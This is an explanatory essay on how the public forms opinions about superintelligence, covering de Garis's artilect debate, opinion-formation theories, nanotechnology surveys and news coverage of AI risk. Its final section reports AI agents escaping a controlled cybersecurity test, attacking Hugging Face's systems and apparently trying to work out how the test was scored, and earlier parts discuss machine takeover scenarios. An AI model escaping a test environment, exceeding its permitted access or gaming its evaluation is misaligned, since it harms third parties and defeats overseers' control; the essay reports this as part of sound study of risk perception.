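# Public opinion on superintelligence before it exists: media coverage, public knowledge and what polls can show

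## The question and its terms: superintelligence, species dominance and informed opinion

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. None exists, as far as anyone knows. AI programs already beat people at particular tasks, some of them very hard, but a superintelligence would far outdo the best physicist at physics, the best general at strategy and the best advocate at persuasion. The idea is decades old. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. The thirty years ended in 2023, which is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, though a weaker reason to dismiss the idea itself.

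The worry about superintelligence is that humans dominate other species because they are the cleverest animals, not the strongest, so a cleverer machine would threaten that position. According to Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*, such a machine might solve all our problems or kill us all, depending on its design. Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The definition includes a future in which people survive but can never regain control of the decisions machines make for them. An accident that killed thousands would not count, and nor would mass unemployment. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is "risky" may have any of these in mind.

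Pollsters now ask the public whether anyone should build a superintelligent machine. Can people give an informed answer when none of them has seen one?

### De Garis and the dominant species

Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher who spent much of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain, named the political form of the question. In his AI Magazine article *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) argued that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. Global politics would then center on the question "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" He called for a world conference about it.

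*The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in the same spring, argues that builders could not guarantee that the machines would stay obedient. An "artilect", de Garis's contraction of "artificial intellect", would be clever enough to redesign itself by trying out changes and keeping the successful ones, a Darwinian process with a good deal of chance in it. People, being less intelligent, could not predict what a given change would do. So even if the builders put sympathy for humans into the first version, they could never be sure that it would survive into later ones. De Garis compared his colleagues to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about nuclear war when they learned that the uranium atom could split, though he thought a bomb had the advantage of not being intelligent.

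De Garis expanded his argument into a book, *The Artilect War*, in 2005, then condensed it into a 2008 paper of the same title for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The paper uses "species dominance" for the question of whether humanity should build machines that could displace it. It estimates that a brain processes up to 10¹⁶ bits a second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and up to 10 bits a second per connection. A handheld device that stored one bit on every atom, which De Garis expected by about 2020 but which did not arrive, would process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as much. The comparison covers only raw switching speed, and De Garis concedes that speed alone is not intelligence and that neuroscience would have to supply the design. The question does not depend on these numbers, because a machine could displace people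 with a far smaller lead.

De Garis expected humanity to split into camps. The Cosmists want to build artilects. They see the machines as the next step in evolution, consider human concerns petty beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and believe that making something godlike would satisfy a religious impulse that the old religions no longer satisfy. De Garis also lists under Cosmism the economic weight of a future robot industry and the military rivalry between the United States and China. These are reasons to expect that somebody will build artilects, but a person can accept both and still oppose building them.

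The Terrans oppose building artilects, mainly because they fear that artilects far enough above us in intelligence might come to regard humans as pests and wipe us out. They also object that the Cosmists would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, and they think time is short because it will be too late to decide once artilects exist. The Cyborgs, who do not appear in the 1990 article, want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. Some hope this would end the dispute between the other two groups. De Garis thought the Terrans would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect and would fight both.

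From there he predicted a war late in this century that would kill billions, a figure he reached by extending a curve through the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. Three wars are very little data for such a large claim. But one can reject the prediction and still ask the question, and the camps remain a usable list of what people might say for and against.

### How the debate was to reach the public

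In a draft of *The Artilect War*, De Garis (2001) set out a theory of how ordinary people would come to care about the issue. He imagined that in about ten years millions of households would own cleaning robots, teaching machines and companion robots that talked reasonably well, and would trade them in every few years for smarter models. The more reflective owners would notice the gap between themselves and their robots closing, and would begin to ask how smart the robots could get, whether they might become a threat, and whether someone should set a limit. The debate would then spread, in the words of the 2008 paper, from "the intellectual technocrats to the general public", and political parties would form around it.

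He was less consistent about the timing. In the 2008 paper, he described the debate as already under way in China and the English-speaking countries, but a few pages later as still largely confined to technical people. By 2012 he hoped cinema would speed things up. According to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), de Garis was advising on a Hollywood film about species dominance and expected the issue to be mainstream by 2014.

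The robots did not arrive when he predicted. Machines that talk well arrived later, mostly as software, and users have watched them improve from version to version, so half of the mechanism is in place. The other half is an inference he took for granted: owners who see a better product must go on to think about a machine that does not exist. Plenty of people may notice that their assistant improves every year without making that inference.

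### The votes after his talks

At the end of his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote yes or no on whether they personally favoured building artilects. In the question, he called them "godlike massively intelligent machines" and included the risk that, once highly advanced, they might choose to "wipe out humanity". He writes that the vote usually split around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60 between Cosmists and Terrans, and he took the near-even split as a sign of how bitter the coming conflict would be.

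It is hard to learn that much from a vote in a lecture hall. The listeners had chosen to attend a talk about superintelligent machines, so they were not a representative sample. They had just heard one man describe the issue in his own terms, and many of them may never have heard another account. Nobody asked for their opinions beforehand, so the vote can't show whether they already held them or got them from the talk. If they voted by raising their hands, they could also see how their neighbours voted. The question assumed that godlike machines are possible and had no "I don't know" option.

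De Garis gives no count of talks or voters either, so the differences between his audiences could be noise, even before considering who was in them. If a population is split exactly in half, a random sample of 100 people will show a split of 60/40 or wider, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time. For a random sample of 50, the figure is about 20%.

Other informal polls of the period at least reported their limits. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported 35 completed forms from a conference at Oxford and a response rate of about 41%. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* describes a poll at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Sixty people answered, out of more than 200 registrations, and about 85% of them thought such AI would be good for humankind. The question differs from de Garis's, so the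 percentages are not directly comparable, but neither the 85% nor his 50/50 result should be taken as the opinion of humankind.

The percentages are less informative than his observation that most people were, like himself, "highly ambivalent", awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the war. If he was right, an even split in a single yes-or-no vote could come from torn people who had to pick a side and might have picked the other one the following week. Two hostile camps of equal size would produce the same result.

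### Science fiction with good publicity

Some of de Garis's contemporaries thought the subject was a media creation. Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, a web page of counter-arguments, complained that the idea of robots superseding us had received a lot of publicity in the national press of many countries, on television and radio, and in popular science journals. He called the idea silly and was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously. His complaint covers robot-takeover arguments in general, of which de Garis's is a typical example. De Garis anticipated this kind of criticism and admits in the 2001 draft that his numbers may sound like science fiction, but his television appearances did not make the subject look more serious.

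Publicity can spread an argument for reasons that have little to do with its merits. This does not make the argument wrong, but it matters when interpreting polls on superintelligence. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, accepts that much popular coverage of AI is sensationalist and potentially misleading, but argues that the public needs "evocative stories" as a way into so technical a subject. Both points can be right, and the story that gets a person interested in AI may also be the source of most of what that person believes about it.

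### Why anyone would ask so early

Even if the public knows the matter mainly from stories, there is a usual argument against waiting until there is something to see. It comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Croy (1996) sets out the argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are and still be able to change the technology. Early on they can change it but do not know enough. By the time they do, other technologies and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol.

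The dilemma is milder in practice than in theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines some forty years of experience with pollution, nuclear power and aviation and finds that regulators often catch up. They do best when the technology is new but the way it causes damage is familiar, or when operators can build precaution into a small number of sites. They struggle with newly identified mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. Superintelligence seems to present all three difficulties. According to the article, catching up late works only if the damage is reversible and causes no sudden collapse. On the Terran view, superintelligence fails that condition, so regulating it after it arrives would be no use.

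Collingridge's remedy was to prefer "corrigible" decisions, meaning those where a mistake comes to light quickly and is easy to undo. By that standard, waiting looks better than building, since a society that waits can still build later, though a Cosmist would count every year of waiting as a loss. Croy objects that we cannot know how much to give up for corrigibility without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge had ruled out forecasting. Croy also thinks that ignorance comes in degrees, and that for most technologies we know more than people did in 1908 but less than we will in hindsight.

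So there is a case for asking the public now, while the answer could still change something. But people then have to answer at the stage of the dilemma when the least is known, and asking them early does not improve their knowledge.

### What people can see already

"Before it exists" needs some care, because the public can already see AI products and AI incidents, but not superintelligence. By late 2026, assistants that write, talk and program are in ordinary use, and people can read about AI systems that did harm or acted against their operators' wishes.

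Confusing superintelligence with current AI leads to bad readings of polls. A woman who answers a question about superintelligence with her office chatbot in mind has given an opinion about the chatbot. Experience with current products may even mislead people about superintelligence. In 1990, de Garis accepted that engineers would build machines that were truly intelligent and totally obedient, but he said those were not his subject. He feared a machine that could rewrite itself, and someone could use an obedient assistant for years and learn little about such a machine. Incidents are more relevant because they show that control can fail, but a failure that engineers notice and repair is weak evidence about a system that could resist the repair. People have to extrapolate from either products or incidents, and they can do it well or badly.

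### Five tests of an informed view

From here on, an informed opinion means a view that passes five tests. Because nobody can yet judge whether a view about superintelligence is correct, the tests cover only whether a person has a view at all and whether they have any basis for it.

1. Awareness. The person has heard of the issue. A survey can name superintelligence or human extinction from AI and ask who has come across it, or it can ask an open question about the dangers people see ahead and count those who bring it up themselves. The second way is much stricter. De Garis's voters would all have passed the first, since he had just told them.

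2. Factual knowledge. The evidence here is a quiz with right answers, because people's own ratings of how much they know are a poor substitute. There are no facts about how a superintelligence behaves, so the items have to cover what surrounds it: whether one exists today, what current systems can do, how developers make them, and what experts disagree about.

3. Grasp of the reasons on both sides. Can a person who would vote with the Terrans explain why anybody is a Cosmist, in terms that a Cosmist would accept? Open-ended answers show this, and so do interviews. A tick in a box does not, since two people can tick the same box, one after weighing the case against and the other without knowing that there is one.

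4. Independence of question wording. Researchers divide a sample at random, put the same question to each half in different words and compare the results. One could run de Garis's question with and without the word "godlike". The two versions do have to ask the same thing. "Should humanity build it despite the risk?" and "Should humanity build it once it is safe?" are different policies, and someone who says no to one and yes to the other is being consistent. Since each person normally sees only one version, this test usually gives a verdict on a group and leaves the individual answers uncertain.

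5. Persistence. The same people, asked again after weeks or months, give the same answer unless they have learned something that would justify a change. This takes a panel, meaning a survey that goes back to the same individuals. Two separate polls that both come out at 50/50 prove very little: if everyone in the country answered by tossing a coin, both polls would show 50/50 and half the population would have switched sides in between. Answers of that kind, made up on the spot by people who hold no view, are what survey researchers call non-attitudes.

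## How people form opinions about a technology they cannot see

The American political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to policy questions were not much more consistent over time than coin tosses. Interviewers put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If everybody either held a fixed view or answered at random, three people in ten held a view and the other seven were guessing.

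Converse's 1964 evidence that people were guessing came from comparing their answers in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If they had been changing their minds gradually as they heard new arguments, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but in general they didn't. Answers to one question, whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, almost perfectly fitted a pattern in which some people had fixed views and the rest answered at random. This was a basic dispute in American politics, yet Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. Researchers still argue about how much of the instability came from faulty questions. Consistent answers would not have proved that people had real opinions either, since someone choosing between two answers by tossing a coin has a one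 in four chance of giving the same answer all three times.

People gave the steadiest answers about jobs and race and less steady ones about foreign aid, while their feelings about their political party were far steadier than their opinions on any policy. Converse attributed these differences to how remote each subject was from people's lives. Superintelligence is more remote than foreign aid, so on his account a poll about it would mostly record guesses. Suppose that only 20% of the public have a real view, that nine in ten of them oppose building it, and that everyone else guesses, splitting evenly. The poll would show 58% against, which suggests a divided public even though nearly everyone with a real view is opposed.

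Converse thought that many of the other 80% had clear feelings about visible groups, even if they could not follow an abstract policy argument. If someone pointed out how a policy was connected to such a group, they judged it by whom it helped or hurt. In the 1960 presidential election, the connection was the Democratic candidate's Catholicism, which almost the entire electorate learned about very quickly. "A few very rich companies are building it" could provide a similar connection for superintelligence. A person could then hold a firm opinion for years on whether to build superintelligence without knowing what it is.

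### People with too many opinions

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people have a jumble of half-examined reasons, which he called considerations, and form an answer from whichever ones come to mind when a pollster asks. His model is called Receive-Accept-Sample, after its three steps.

According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, the more thought people give to an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. They then accept or reject those messages. People resist arguments that clash with their outlook, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. For example, a man who distrusts big business may agree with an advertisement for superintelligence until he learns that big companies paid for it.

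People sample their considerations during the interview. They average the ones in their heads at that moment, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, and recent ones come to mind more easily. Suppose a woman has four considerations about superintelligence. It might cure her mother's illness, make the country richer and put her son out of work, and a scientist on the radio warned that it could kill everyone. If she thinks of the first three, she leans in favour by two to one. If the pollster rings on the evening of the broadcast, she may think of the scientist, her son and the cure, and lean against by the same margin, though her beliefs are the same. Converse might have said she had no attitude, whereas in Zaller's account she has several. De Garis's "highly ambivalent" audiences sound more like Zaller's public than Converse's.

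The first two steps give a simple relation for how likely a message is to change someone's opinion:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance given reception)

Attention to politics has opposite effects on whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. *The RAS Model*, a paper that tests the theory on the free-trade debate in the 1988 Canadian election, stresses that reception and acceptance work differently. Attentive people receive far more messages, but they also know more reasons to reject an unwelcome one.

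In an invented example, a government campaigns for building superintelligence as fast as possible. Among the public are 3,000 people who now oppose this and whose values incline them to oppose it, with 1,000 at each of three levels of attention to politics.

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it, once received | Chance of changing | Number who change, out of 1,000 |
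|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 80 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 300 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 90 |

Inattentive people would be easy to persuade, but hardly any of them hear the campaign. Nearly all of the most attentive people hear it, and nearly all reject it. People in the middle hear enough of it and know too little to resist, so they change their minds more than three times as often as either of the other groups. With these numbers, the middle group changes its mind more often than the most attentive group as long as fewer than one in three of the most attentive accept what they hear.

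The middle group changes most only if the attentive have a reason to resist the message, and on a new subject they may not have one. If no party or familiar public figure has taken a side on superintelligence, even a well-informed voter can't tell whether the message comes from her own camp. With acceptance at 0.80 for everyone, 80 of the inattentive change their minds, 400 of the middle group and 720 of the attentive. If very heavy coverage raises reception to 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 while acceptance stays as in the table, 560 of the inattentive change and only 95 of the attentive. So Zaller's model implies that the attentive would shift first on superintelligence, and that the middle would become the most movable group only after politicians had taken sides.

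The relation covers one message at a time. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended it to two opposing streams of messages. Either or both can affect a person, and the balance between them changes over time. This is closer to the debate over AI, in which people often hear warnings and promises in the same week.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, written twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012) kept the core of his model but decided that he had overstated how much leaders shape opinion. Research by Gabriel Lenz had shown that voters readily repeat their party's line on an issue but give it little weight when they vote. Zaller also thought he had neglected latent opinions, which polls can miss until something brings them out. His example is President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although no poll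 at the time showed so deep a commitment. People who show little interest in a survey question about superintelligence may have a latent opinion about being ruled by a machine, and it is hard to see how a pollster would find it in advance.

### Why learning the science rarely pays

Converse and Zaller both describe a public that knows little about most issues. Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein, two communication researchers, argued in 2005 that this ignorance is often sensible when the issue is a new technology. A person who spent a month studying machine learning would form a better-founded opinion but would gain almost no extra influence over whether anyone builds superintelligence. Most people have better uses for their time, so they take shortcuts, relying on the aspects of the subject that the media emphasise and on values they already hold.

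In a column, Scheufele compares this with flying. Passengers do not study aircraft maintenance, but some choose a large airline over a cheap one, and many trust that regulators have made flying safer. He calls this habit "low-information rationality", the political scientist Samuel Popkin's term for using the information that is easiest to get instead of all that exists. UW–Madison's *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology* advised scientists to get their message into the mainstream media before their opponents did.

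Trust is harder to justify as a shortcut for forming opinions about superintelligence than for deciding whether to fly. Investigators have published the causes of aircraft crashes for about a century, and a passenger who knows nothing about engines can rely on that record. Superintelligence has no record, so nobody can check whether the people and institutions the public trusts on the subject deserve that trust. Relying on them may still be the best use of a busy person's time, but it is much easier to show that this saves effort than that it leads to sound opinions.

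### Nanotechnology in 2004

Researchers could study how people formed opinions about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, when most had never knowingly encountered it. Flagg (2005) reviewed twenty research documents for a network of science museums in *Nanotechnology and the Public*. Fewer than half of adults in the United States, Canada and Britain had heard of nanotechnology, and about a fifth could offer some definition. Some respondents thought "nano" was a Spanish word or a name for a grandmother. Unlike superintelligence, however, nanotechnology was already used in products people could buy, such as sunscreens and tennis rackets.

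Scheufele and Lewenstein surveyed 706 American adults by telephone in the autumn of 2004. Respondents got an average of four out of six true-or-false statements right, compared with the three expected from guessing. They did well on the statement that nanotechnology was the next industrial revolution and badly on the size of a nanometre, which is roughly what one would expect if they had followed the coverage but not learned the science. *How the Public Makes Sense of Nanotechnology* (2005), a summary from the US National Cancer Institute, reports that most had a positive attitude, and that the researchers attributed much of this to coverage that emphasised the technology's promise.

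Flagg reports that half of the sample supported the use of nanotechnology and 42% backed federal funding for it. Among people who had already heard of nanotechnology, 49% backed the funding, compared with 22% of those who had not. This gap may not mean that people come to like a technology as they learn about it. When Scheufele and Lewenstein controlled for respondents' backgrounds and other characteristics, attention to science news still predicted support, but factual knowledge no longer did. In a separate analysis of the same data, knowledge was less strongly associated with support among people who were worried about nanotechnology than among those who were not.

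Religion was one of the shortcuts people used to judge nanotechnology. Scheufele sorted respondents by whether they supported the technology and whether they were informed about it. According to the Foresight Institute's *Claim public nano views based on heuristics not tech literacy*, both informed and uninformed supporters reported less religious guidance in their lives. In a later telephone survey of 1,015 adults, *Making sense of policy choices* (Ho, Scheufele and Corley, 2010) again found less support for funding among highly religious people.

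These surveys collected data from each person only once, so they can't show what caused what. Heavy readers of science news may have become supporters because of what they read, but it is just as possible that they read science news because they already liked technology.

Flagg's review also describes another survey relevant to polling on extinction, which asked 1,536 Americans which of five risks of nanotechnology was the most important to avoid. The loss of personal privacy was chosen by 32%. The uncontrollable spread of tiny robots, nanotechnology's closest equivalent to a takeover scenario, came last. When people judge an unfamiliar technology, they may focus on a harm they already know.

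### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

To measure how information affects opinion, researchers have to control who receives it. Braman, Kahan and colleagues did this in an online experiment in December 2006, which they reported in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) and published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009. They drew about 1,850 Americans from a standing panel of some 40,000. About 1,500 read only a short neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs in random order, one on benefits such as better treatments and cheaper energy, and one on risks such as invisible surveillance devices and harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then said whether the benefits would outweigh the risks or the risks would outweigh the benefits, and whether slightly or greatly.

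In the group that saw only the definition, 53% had previously heard "nothing at all" about nanotechnology and another 28% had heard "just a little". About 90% still had an opinion, according to a research brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009). Among people who had heard some or a lot, 81% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks and 17% thought the opposite. The rest were much more evenly split, at 47% to 40%.

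Other researchers had seen the same pattern and inferred that the public would warm to nanotechnology as it learned more. Braman and colleagues doubted this, because people who were familiar with nanotechnology also worried less about nuclear power, private gun ownership, mad cow disease and pornography. Learning about nanotechnology would not reduce those other worries, so something else probably makes certain people both relaxed about risk and curious about new technology. Dan Kahan, the Yale law professor who led the research, said in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that technology enthusiasts hear about new technologies before other people do.

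He suggested that this factor was cultural outlook, meaning a person's preferences about how society should work. The questionnaire measured it on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Communitarians put the group's interests ahead of personal freedom. According to the theory of cultural cognition, people fit their beliefs about risk to these preferences. Individualists tend to dismiss warnings about technology because accepting them would justify restraints on markets. Egalitarians and communitarians take the warnings more seriously because they already blame commerce and industry for inequality and selfishness.

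The table gives average answers on a scale from 1, where the risks greatly outweigh the benefits, to 4, where the benefits greatly outweigh the risks.

| Group | Read the definition only | Read both paragraphs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Whole sample | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The average for the whole sample barely moved, and people who had been unfamiliar with nanotechnology became no more favourable overall, but the two groups moved in opposite directions. When people had only a definition, their outlook made little difference to their answers. The differences appeared once they had information to interpret, as Zaller's model would predict, since people can apply their values to a subject only if they can see the connection.

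The gap among readers of the balanced text was only 0.24 on a four-point scale, so Kahan (2010) overstated it in *Fixing the Communications Failures* when he wrote that they "immediately splintered into highly polarized factions". The information group was also small, so each of the four combinations of outlook probably contained only about ninety people, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction. The experiment is decent evidence that balanced information need not bring people together, but it provides little evidence of how far apart information might drive them and none of whether the effect outlasted the questionnaire.

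### The quarrel that never came

Braman and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become a focus of cultural conflict, as nuclear power had, although they did not think this inevitable. They expected a wider split outside the laboratory, where people choose sources that suit them.

Press coverage of nanotechnology stayed thin, and in surveys up to 2008 about half of respondents still said they knew nothing about it. A representative German survey, described in *Nanoview*, a project of the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), also found that the public knew little. Nanotechnology products spread, but most people never formed the kind of opinion that starts a political fight.

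Both the hopeful and the gloomy forecasts about nanotechnology turned out to be wrong, but neither was properly tested, because both assumed that the public would learn about the technology. More coverage might have led to cultural conflict, or the effect in the experiment may have been too weak to appear outside it.

The public may not receive superintelligence as quietly as it received nanotechnology. Nanotechnology reached people inside products such as sunscreen, whereas people talk to AI systems directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI as We Describe It* that people may draw more on personal experience when they discuss language models than they did with nanotechnology, because they can try the models themselves. That experience should make them less dependent on media frames when they judge a chatbot, though not necessarily when they judge a superintelligence.

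### What each side predicts for superintelligence

The abstract of the experiment, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), uses the term "familiarity hypothesis" for the optimistic view that support grows as awareness spreads. This view assumes both that information brings people's opinions closer together and that those opinions will converge on support, though the first could easily be true without the second.

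There was some evidence that people see nanotechnology more favourably after learning about it. In twelve American focus groups that Flagg describes, 16% of participants thought at the start that its benefits would exceed its risks. After they read and discussed a short document, 41% thought so, and fewer said they didn't know. But the same people answered both times, and Braman and colleagues had criticised similar surveys because participants may change their answers to look open-minded. The increase also doesn't show whose opinions changed. If it came mostly from people who already liked technology, they and the other participants could have ended up further apart than they began.

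For superintelligence, the claim that information raises approval is weaker than the claim that it brings people's opinions closer together. A balanced briefing on superintelligence has to mention human extinction, whereas one on nanotechnology in 2006 could mention harmful particles and add that research was not yet conclusive. After reading the superintelligence briefing, people with different values might well agree that it should not be built. Someone who thinks information shapes opinion should therefore expect balanced material to reduce "don't know" answers and narrow the gaps between groups, without predicting whether average approval will rise or fall.

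If values decide how people read information, a briefing on superintelligence should widen the gaps between people with different outlooks and perhaps leave average opinion unchanged. But the average could also stay the same because people had paid no attention, and an unchanged total can hide people switching sides. To distinguish these cases, a survey would need to measure people's outlooks first and then give the briefing to a random part of the sample.

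The harder problem for this side is to predict which groups will join which camp. By analogy with nanotechnology, hierarchical individualists would lean towards the Cosmists, since a ban would restrain enterprise, and egalitarian communitarians towards the Terrans. But a person who values hierarchy may object strongly to a machine at the top of it. An individualist may resent a company that risks his life without asking him, which is one of the Terrans' own complaints. An egalitarian could hope that superintelligence will end poverty. If the theory's supporters could count any of these patterns as a success after seeing the results, the theory would predict very little, so they need to say in advance which way each group will lean.

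If Scheufele and Lewenstein's account is right, public opinion will follow the tone of media coverage and people's existing trust in science, and teaching the public more about AI will make little difference to support for it.

Few researchers have tested any of this on superintelligence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and early 2025. It found that artificial general intelligence, which is less advanced than superintelligence, was "almost absent" from the empirical work.

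## News coverage of AI risk and what the public notices

Between 1986 and 2016, the New York Times published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) drew on more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots from an archive of over three million articles. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how hopeful it was about AI, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Coverage was lowest in 1995, after a long slump in the field, and rose sharply from late 2009.

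The share of AI articles expressing one fear on the list, losing control of powerful AI, more than tripled after the 1980s. But it started from a very low level, since the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express that fear. The increase is believable, but its size is less certain.

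Fast and Horvitz used the Times as a proxy for public opinion. As a check, they trained a program to find the same fear in Reddit comments about AI and saw a similar rise between 2010 and 2015. But people who discuss AI on Reddit aren't representative of the public, and some of them were probably discussing Times articles.

Stories about AI risk were rare in the Wall Street Journal before 2016 and have been a persistent topic since, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). Coverage of AI in general rose sharply in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news reports of harm from AI, shows that incidents are getting more attention but make up a shrinking share of all AI news. For example, if AI news grows tenfold and incident stories grow fourfold, the share of incident stories falls by 60%, but a regular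 reader sees four times as many of them.

### Which risks get the space

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which AI risks the news covers. They searched a global news database for 40 AI-related terms and collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. After filtering out press-release services and similar sites, they had about 178,000 links, but they could retrieve the text of only 31,252 articles because of paywalls and dead pages.

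GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised every harm in them. It then sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Its sorting agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300 harms. The model found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles, and one article could count under several categories.

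Economic, social and environmental harm was the most common category in South Africa, where it appeared in 45% of the articles that reported any harm, and in the United States, at 37%. In the other four countries, misuse by malicious people, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, was most common. Fears about superintelligence belong mostly under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers chatbots that make mistakes or have weak safeguards. This category reached 20% in the United States and 21% in Israel and was lower elsewhere. Only about 40% of the collected articles reported any harm, so even if every article in this category had been about human extinction, those articles would have made up at most about one in twelve of the AI articles collected.

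The researchers also sorted American outlets by political leaning, using the ratings of a fact-checking website.

| Risk | All US outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

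Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets often meant different things by the same risk. Left-leaning outlets covered discrimination through stories about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and right-leaning outlets through stories about chatbots biased against conservatives. Left-leaning coverage of safety failures described flimsy safeguards, while right-leaning coverage described AI that might wipe out humankind or escape human control. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this last contrast but no counts, and the right-leaning group had only about 460 articles, so the contrast is weak evidence that extinction is a right-wing topic.

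They see signs that the parties may take up AI risk as a political issue. In Zaller's model, that would make the most attentive readers harder to persuade.

### A cautious press

North American newspapers' stories about AI carry more warnings than those published elsewhere, but their coverage of most subjects is negative. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They asked two language models to state the moral of each story in one sentence. The morals of North American stories tended to be about risk, greed and bias, while those from the other regions tended to be about progress and cooperation.

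The researchers' search also returned articles that were not really about AI, and they used 4,000 of these, from the same outlets, for comparison. In North America, 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of the others. In the other regions, 13–15% of the AI articles and 15–25% of the others were negative. North American outlets were more negative about AI than outlets elsewhere, but less negative about AI than about other subjects.

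North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. The adjustment probably also removed some of the caution they wanted to measure, since an article that warns about AI is often negative because of the warning. The comparison with non-AI articles is better evidence that the negativity extends beyond coverage of AI.

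Two other studies suggest that elite newspapers have not simply hyped AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three American dailies, found a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. All three papers presented AI as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*.

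Research of this kind is still scarce, as *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes in its review of work on AI discourse. Allaham and colleagues, like Piper and Pearman, used article collections that end in autumn 2024, before the events that made loss of control a major news story.

### July to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a controlled cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, and METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

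In early September, a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed him. Two days later, the evening newscasts of ABC and NBC led with the danger of AI. One source for this is *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), a complaint about the coverage published by NewsBusters, a conservative media watchdog.

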